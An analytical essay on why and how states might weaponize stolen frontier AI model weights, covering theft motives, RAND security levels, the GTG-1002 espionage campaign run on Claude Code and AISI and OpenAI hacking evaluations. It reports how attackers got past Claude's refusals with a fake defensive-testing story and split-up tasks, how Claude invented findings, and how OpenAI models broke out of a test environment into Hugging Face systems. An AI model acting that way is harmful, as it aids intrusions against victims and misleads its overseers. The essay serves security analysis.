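# Keeping Rival States from Weaponizing Stolen AI Models

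## Three reasons to keep a model from being stolen

Model weights are the billions of numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Theft is a concern for these closed models, especially frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

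In late September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), wrote to AI companies, days after he held a hearing on a US–China agreement about catastrophic AI risks. He warned that a non-state actor could steal a model and that the United States could lose its lead. Neither warning covers a state that steals a model to attack someone with it, because that state may have no hope of taking the lead, or no interest in it.

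In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies asking about theft by states. One question, reprinted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), was how many Chinese nationals have "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets". Senator Banks's office (2026) described the technology at stake as critical to national security and economic leadership, which combines two different concerns.

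Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since warned that foreign governments could use its newest models in cyberattacks. The warning appears in the company's filing for a stock-market listing, which Johnson (2026) reviews in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*. Anthropic also expects foreign governments, among others, to try harder to gain access to these models as they become better at hacking. A government can gain access by stealing a model or by opening accounts under false names.

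### What a thief gets

Paying customers don't have access to a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor what they ask for. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, through such monitoring, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned the accounts and reported them.

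The developer can also end the service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The shutdown would have immediately cut off a foreign agency that relied on a paid account, but not one with its own copy of the weights. *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with the security executive Alex Stamos about the episode.

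A thief can also get around a model's safeguards. Stamos described two kinds in Fable. Anthropic retrained the model to refuse offensive hacking requests, and it added a classifier, a simpler program that reads each prompt before the model does and can cut the connection. A thief who copies the weights does not get the classifier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards reside in the weights, so the thief does get the refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them with further training. A thief who stole Mythos would not need to, because it comes from the same base as Fable but without the retraining. Stamos says it will write an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for anyone who asks.

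Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that stolen closed weights would pose similar risks to open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

A thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and computing power to run it, according to a 2024 study of weight security by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into. Engineers can memorise it and take it with them, or a thief might infer it from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At that rate, generating a trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, would cost less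 than $5 million, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. These figures are old and today's models have different prices, but the main reason to steal a model is that running one costs far less than making one.

A model's weights alone do not show a thief how to make the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture and little else about a developer's research. He makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, since a thief could question it about them. He adds that anyone skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

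A country that steals a model does not get the hardware either. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. The comments leaked, and Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* took them as proof that the chip shortage holds China back. Stolen weights would not end that shortage. But Liang was talking about training, and running a finished model for a limited purpose takes far fewer chips. A country with too few chips to catch up might still be able to use a stolen model in an attack.

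### The three goals

Preventing non-state misuse means keeping dangerous abilities from individuals, criminals and terrorist groups. Denying a lead means stopping a rival state from using theft to catch up or pull ahead in AI capability. Preventing state weaponization means stopping a state from using stolen weights for cyberattack, weapons development or influence campaigns. The same security measures can serve all three goals, which is probably why people seldom distinguish them, but the goals differ in whom those measures have to keep out.

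| Goal | Feared thief | What makes a capability valuable to the thief | Relative or absolute capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing non-state misuse | Individuals, criminals, terrorist groups | It stands in for expertise the thief lacks | Absolute: whether the model can get a novice to a working attack |
| Denying a lead | A rival state with a frontier AI programme | It saves years of research, or speeds up the building of the next model | Relative: the gap between the thief's best model and the developer's |
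| Preventing state weaponization | Any state with hackers, a weapons programme or a propaganda service | It adds to operations the state already runs | Mostly absolute: what damage the model can do to a target, given the target's defences |

Arguments for protecting models often shift from the reason in one row to the reason in another. *AI Security Priorities* warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage", which is a worry about the lead. Transformer argues that the US should act on Chinese AI for national security and that economics has little to do with it, then explains that advanced models increasingly look like weapons and that it is bad for the United States if China has better ones. The resemblance to weapons is a reason to prevent state weaponization, since a weapon can kill people even if the other side has a better one. Concern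 about China having better models instead supports denying a lead.

Suppose a state steals the weights of today's best model and the developer releases a much stronger one next year. The theft has then lost most of its value in the race between the two countries, but the old model still works as well as it did on the day of the theft for attacking a water utility that has not repaired its software since. The model stops being useful for such attacks when defenders improve, and the developer's next release will help them do that only if they can use it.

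North Korea is the clearest case of a state that matters for preventing weaponization but hardly matters for preserving the American lead in AI. It has no known frontier AI programme. Even with the weights of the best American model, it would lack the chips, training methods and research staff to build a successor, so the American lead would barely change. But North Korea also has experienced hackers, who would be given any stolen model that finds software flaws. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. Preventing weaponization therefore means guarding against theft by North Korea and a good many other states that pose little threat to the lead.

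Banerjee's list of motives for theft includes selling the model to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, although he doubts that it would fetch such a price. A country with good hackers and no chips could steal a model for a country with chips. Banerjee assumes that only countries in the race for the most advanced AI would buy. That is reasonable if the buyer wants to speed up its own research, which he considers the most valuable use. He imagines a thief taking an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast and using it at home. But a buyer might instead want to break into networks, a use Banerjee includes under removing a model's guardrails for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. A state with no AI programme could want a model for any of those purposes.

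Other motives on the list fall outside all three goals or would matter little to a government. Banerjee thinks a thief would make no money selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more hardware and could charge less. Activists might publish the weights on principle, but he expects states not to, because revealing the theft would hurt them diplomatically. He also suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and use it to recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. The developer couldn't test a copy that a state runs quietly for its own operators.

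Which states count as rivals depends on the developer's home government. For China, the main rival is the United States, and the models to guard are those that Chinese companies have not published. RAND's evidence on the scale of state hacking starts with the United States, whose spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and whose Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for such work in 2020. An FBI director has implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Every major power runs operations that a frontier model could improve, so each has a reason to want a model it controls.

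Since June, friendly governments have also had a reason to steal American models. Hendrix noted alarm among foreign governments about relying on models that Washington can switch off case by case. Having the weights is the only form of access that nobody can revoke. This does not show that any ally is planning a theft, but it does mean that "rival" can include friendly governments here.

### Five levels of protection

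RAND's study supplies the scale people now use to discuss how well model weights should be protected. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways of gaining access to weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-ins. They had the experts rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed to stop one class, and includes everything in the levels below.

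| Level | Attacks that such a system can likely stop | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more skilled hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
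| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The scale classifies attackers, not their aims, but it matches the three goals fairly well. RAND puts terrorist organisations and criminal syndicates at SL3, so a developer whose only aim is to prevent non-state misuse could reasonably stop there. Both of the other goals start at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but within reach of the two stronger ones, so a company moving up from SL3 has to defend against methods it could previously ignore. SL4 calls for four independent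 layers of security and hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. SL5 calls for eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The two state goals may again require different levels of security. SL4 may do little to protect the American lead, because the thief that matters most to that lead is China, which is also the most likely to make the theft a top priority. But SL4 may be enough to stop the many states that would like a better hacking tool and can mount only standard operations. A developer that cannot reach SL5 can therefore still help prevent weaponization by reaching SL4, provided that nobody who gets past it sells the weights to others.

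RAND's experts disagreed widely about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, developers can reliably prevent weaker states from weaponizing stolen models, but can only make theft slower and more expensive for the strongest ones. Current security falls short of both goals. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public commitment.

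### The record so far

As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases were a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak does not count as theft, but a leak also means the weights are no longer secret.

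Fireworks AI, an American company that gives developers access to open-weight models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a well-known criminal group with financial motives carried out the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg story, adds that in some cases the group reached partly built AI models. On 24 October intruders broke in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the customer notice to 9 November, and Inc. Russia reports that the company's statement that day lists model weights among the compromised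 data.

It is unclear whose weights they were. Given the company's business, they may well be from open-weight models that customers had adapted for their own use. None of the accounts describes them as frontier weights or connects a government to either breach. Nobody had identified the second group of intruders when UNN wrote. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* cites a TechCrunch report that Fireworks believes this group also wanted money, possibly from reselling stolen access to language models.

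So it is probably no longer accurate to say that no theft of model weights has been confirmed. As of mid-November 2026, however, no public source had confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. It is hard to say how reassuring that is. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders at that level usually go undiscovered for years. The lack of public confirmation is what we would expect if no state had tried, and roughly what we would expect if one had succeeded last year. For now, claims about what a state would do with stolen weights are inferences from what the models can do and from what states already do without them.

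### Four questions for any capability

Whether a given capability deserves protection against intelligence services turns on four questions.

1. What is the marginal uplift? This is what the stolen model adds to what the thief could do with its own experts, its own models, open-weight models and paid access. It is a subtraction, and the second term keeps growing. Banerjee makes the point about price: if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, frontier weights aren't worth much on the margin. A state can also try distillation, training its own model on another's outputs, which copies some abilities without taking the weights. An impressive demonstration by a frontier model therefore settles little until someone has tried the same task with the best model that anyone can download.

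2. Does harm follow even if the state never catches up? Imagine that the developer keeps its lead forever. If stolen weights help a state shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital is no better off for the lead. If the state uses them only to speed up its own AI research, and the research never gets anywhere, most of the harm disappears. A capability of that kind may still deserve the strongest protection available, but the reason would be denying a lead.

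3. Can the state run the model at useful scale? The answer depends on the job. Banerjee says that Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI in selling access to the public, and he is probably right, but a few dozen operators working against chosen targets need a tiny fraction of that capacity. A campaign that writes to millions of people individually needs more of it, and a state that wants to run thousands of copies as AI researchers runs into Liang's problem.

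4. Do defenders hold the same capability? More than 70 companies, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, argued in a public letter in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. With software this can work: a defender who has the same model can find the flaw first and repair it, if there is time. It works much less well for a pathogen, where knowing how someone made it does not produce a vaccine by the following week. And an unreleased model is the worst one to lose, because at the moment of the theft the thief has it and nearly all the defenders do not. The June order created a milder version of the same gap, since it took Fable and Mythos away from the people protecting networks along with everyone else, and Stamos and a group of other security leaders wrote to the government asking it to reverse course.

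## The espionage campaign that ran on Claude in 2025

In 2025, hackers used Claude accounts to run an espionage campaign, the closest thing on record to a state attack with a stolen frontier model. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. In a shorter version of its report on its website, the company said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not publish its evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times story cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

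The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

### What Claude did and what people did

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software for a user. They built a program around it that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. They also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

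An attack began when a person named a target. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what it found. A person read the report and decided whether to break in. Once inside, Claude collected login details and tested which systems they opened, while people approved their use on the more sensitive ones. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and a person decided what to take. Claude kept notes throughout so an operator could resume the work days later. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 eventually handed its access to other teams.

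In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, a database theft took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. These percentages measure effort, but the few minutes of human work included choosing the victim and deciding when to break in.

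The cover story worked long enough for the hackers to launch their campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved the classifiers that detect hacking requests. The bans ended GTG-1002's access to Claude but could not remove the group from networks it had already entered.

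During the campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the account

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or traces of malicious files, which other organisations can look for on their own systems. Anthropic published none, as both *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* and the security expert Kevin Beaumont pointed out. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic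 also hurt its case by getting the speed of the attack wrong. The web version first claimed thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time. But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work that Claude did, and it doesn't measure how often Claude refused. The attackers' cover story and their splitting of tasks also partly explain why Claude helped them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes asking Claude outright for a hacking program and being refused,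 then notes that people have used role-play to get around such refusals since the first days of ChatGPT.

Other critics questioned whether the campaign was new. Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything, and some researchers thought AI agents did little that decades-old hacking tools could not. There is no real dispute about the tools, because Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts saw the novelty in how the attacks were orchestrated and in their volume. The disagreement is about how much Claude did without help, and only Anthropic and the hackers have the records that could settle it.

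Anthropic has since become more forthcoming. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators of compromise for several newer campaigns. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report still doesn't give figures for the overall scale of misuse. None of this verifies the 2025 account, but later cases, some from other companies, make it easier to believe that state hackers would build an operation around a commercial model.

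### State hackers in 2026

The clearest of these cases involves Russia. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

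AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to direct guests to malicious downloads. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. People still chose each target. Anthropic said that humans often oversaw the operations in its report rather than carrying them out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

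Another group in the September report, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not say that they worked for the state. They also had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. In a month, one project aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

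Other developers have seen state hackers use their models. A month before Anthropic described GTG-1002, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. In one case from that report, accounts used the models to write phishing messages and scripts. Their targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, suggested that they served Chinese intelligence. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught a suspected China-linked hacker using Gemini, Google's model, at several stages of an intrusion, from researching targets to extracting data. In both cases, the model mostly acted as an assistant.

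By November 2026 Google was describing something closer to GTG-1002. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had evidence of a China-linked group building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also found a server whose software compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit without human involvement. The operator left comments in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but nothing published connects the server to a government.

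Attackers no longer have to build such systems themselves. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated attacks, since at least August against organisations in government, defence, energy and other sectors.

Russian companies are targets as well. F6, a Russian security company, told CNews that at least nine state-aligned groups had used AI tools against Russian targets in 2026, compared with isolated cases the year before. In October, F6 had not seen a fully autonomous AI attack outside a laboratory, and it said such attacks are hard to carry out and take a lot of resources. *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, by the security company TrendAI, examines hackers aligned with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to LBC's summary of the findings, *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, North Koreans used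 chatbots to answer technical questions in live job interviews at companies they wanted to infiltrate, and Iranian-linked groups researched electricity infrastructure.

The account of GTG-1002 in which people picked the targets and a model did much of the work has held up fairly well. That division of labour may still be unusual among misuse cases of all kinds. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Anthropic data on 832 accounts, of which 67.3 percent used AI to write malicious software and only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered.

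### The same campaign on stolen weights

Suppose GTG-1002 had stolen Claude's weights and run the campaign on its own machines.

| Step | With rented access in 2025 | With a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to cooperate | Operators invented a cover story and split up the work | Operators train away the refusals and state their real purpose |
| Running the model | Anthropic supplied the hardware | The state supplies chips and engineers |
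| Finding flaws and stealing data | Claude did most of the work, and Anthropic could see the requests | The model does the same work, and only the thief has the record |
| Checking the results | People checked for invented findings | People still have to check |
| Avoiding detection | Both Anthropic and the victim could notice | Only the victim's side can notice |
| After discovery | Anthropic banned the accounts and warned victims | Nobody can switch off the copy, and victims get no warning from the developer |

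Removing a model's refusals might make an attack more effective as well as easier to run. In 2025 the operators had to hide the purpose of the attack from Claude, so each copy worked without information about what the others' tasks were for. A model given the whole plan could probably coordinate the steps better, but nobody has published a test of how much difference this makes.

The loss of warnings may matter most to the victims. Anthropic's records covered about 30 targets, so one investigation could alert organisations that had noticed nothing. If the same attacks came from a stolen copy of Claude, each victim would have to discover the intrusion itself, and a victim that did would not know which other organisations had been targeted.

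Some thieves would have trouble getting the hardware to run a stolen model, although a modest data centre could probably handle GTG-1002's traffic, which peaked at several requests per second. Hackers without a data centre are already looking for alternatives. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account and then tried to get more graphics processors, the chips that run these models. Someone who ran stolen weights that way would risk leaving a copy where the victim or the cloud company could find it.

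The weights also come without Claude Code or the program GTG-1002 built around it, but that is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025. Anthropic says PentAGI, a framework for AI-run attacks that anyone can download, reproduces much of the same structure. The automated server Google found was connected to several commercial models and several local ones, so attackers can evidently build one system and change the model it uses.

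A state that stole Claude's weights would also get the model's tendency to invent results. It could try to train this out, but the developer has strong commercial reasons to do the same and more people to work on it. The stolen copy would improve only if the state's own engineers worked on it, while paying customers get each new version on release. The state would also still need people who know which targets matter and can tell a real password from an invented one.

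Defenders could still detect an attack run on a stolen model. Google says that automated attack frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A thief escapes the developer's monitoring, but a hospital or ministry with good defences can still see someone scanning its network.

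### Why steal what you can rent?

Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, told LBC that state-backed attackers don't need to own the most advanced models as long as they have access to them.

A good deal of evidence supports him. The Russian campaign ran on a commercial model and collected hundreds of gigabytes of data. An attacker who loses one account can open another or use somebody else's. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model, and either sell them or use them to run attacks. The customer gets the bill, and the attack looks like the customer's own traffic. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Hackers can also spread their work over several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so that no single developer sees all of it.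 And an ordinary commercial model is good enough for the kind of campaign observed so far, which, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and software that nobody had updated.

However, Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, threat reports are misleading, because they describe only the hackers who accepted the risk and got caught. A cautious intelligence service that ran everything on its own machines would not appear in them. The reports therefore show that some states, but not necessarily all, find renting access to a model acceptable. Monitoring also has consequences for the hackers it catches, since Anthropic's staff could read what a Russian espionage group was looking for, and they passed intelligence to governments.

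How much that matters depends on the operation. A group that wants a ministry's emails may not care if someone notices next month, because it will already have them. Stealing a model gives such a group little beyond convenience. Secrecy matters more to a state that collects zero-days, since each one is useful only until the software's maker learns of it, and an AI developer that sees a customer discover one can warn the maker. The work GTG-10007 did on Claude would have been much safer on a private copy. So would an operation to hide inside a power company's network for years in case of war, because a single warning to the company could undo all of it. A stolen model offers these operations secrecy, and the state can keep using it indefinitely. An open-weight model offers both as well, so stealing a closed one adds less.

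Renting also works only for models that are on sale. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, though its monitoring could have missed something. At least one group, the Russian-speaking criminal group GTG-50020, has tried and failed to reach an unreleased version of Claude. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model. It wanted access and showed no sign of trying to steal the weights. An intelligence service that wanted the same model and could not rent it would have a reason to try stealing them.

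## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra as network attackers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that the company suggested it was too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic launched the model alongside Project Glasswing. ARY News's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival labs and other companies. Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5, one of the two models in the Commerce Department's June order.

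OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Both decisions control what customers can do, but neither would hinder a state that had copied the weights. The risk from theft therefore depends on how good these models are at attacking networks, and how much they would add for a government that already employs skilled hackers.

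### An attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also lists reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works, as part of the attack. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A model gets a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens for each attempt.

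AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. The institute also sets shorter puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real attack requires doing many things in the right order.

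AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in the model's development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those results, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
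| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 originally scored two in ten. With only ten attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between three completions and six. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint improved, because no model had completed it before. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office part of that network, before it reached the industrial equipment.

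The two checkpoints have the same name, so a developer can't use one version's test results to judge what a thief would get. The thief might take a later version that is considerably better. A state could also use more than AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

The simulations are easier to attack than real networks because they have no active defenders, lack much of the security software that companies normally use, and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

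A test that ignores alarms could badly overstate a model's usefulness for long-term spying, which has to stay hidden. A military that wants to shut down as many networks as possible on the first day of a war can tolerate alarms if it finishes before anyone responds. The AISI results are a better guide to that kind of attack than to spying.

One well-known case happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained login credentials and found a previously unknown flaw on the way. They blame OpenAI's poor containment and object to press accounts of models that had "gone rogue". We can't estimate from one break-in how often such an attack would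 work.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to running hacking operations at scale. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the work of finding useful flaws and writing exploits.

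A model can reach Critical in two ways, both involving hardened systems, which their makers have specially strengthened against attack. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later.

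OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some ordinary research tools. The model could run up to 64 helper agents. Staff supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit. The test copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, so staff asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit lets an attacker run commands on a person's computer once the browser opens a malicious file. This is one way to get the initial access that AISI gives the models it tests.

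In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

Benchmark results support the same conclusion but need more careful interpretation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. OpenAI thinks some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had not been told about.

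Astra also does well at reverse engineering, a weakness of earlier models. In March, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that models performed much worse when an attack required it. Six months later, Astra solved 99.2 percent of OpenAI's reverse-engineering problems within four tries, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, was more cautious. It wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against any fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 problems in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. It found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra scored 52 percent for evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's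 51 percent.

This is hard to reconcile fully with the Critical rating, which depends on hardened targets. "Hardened" may mean different things in the two cases, and OpenAI may have let Astra run for longer. OpenAI is sensibly withholding the product names because some copies may still be vulnerable, but this stops outsiders from checking. The framework also requires exploits in "many" systems, and OpenAI has described only two such tests in detail. Still, a model that can break into a current browser in under two days would interest any intelligence service, whether or not the Critical rating is justified.

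### What the policies require for the weights

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the security measures required for any model at the High level. They include giving staff only the access they need, strong login checks, encryption, several layers of defence, constant monitoring, simulated attacks and independent audits. OpenAI aligns them with general standards such as ISO 27001, which many ordinary companies use. The list does not include the hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data that RAND calls for at SL4.

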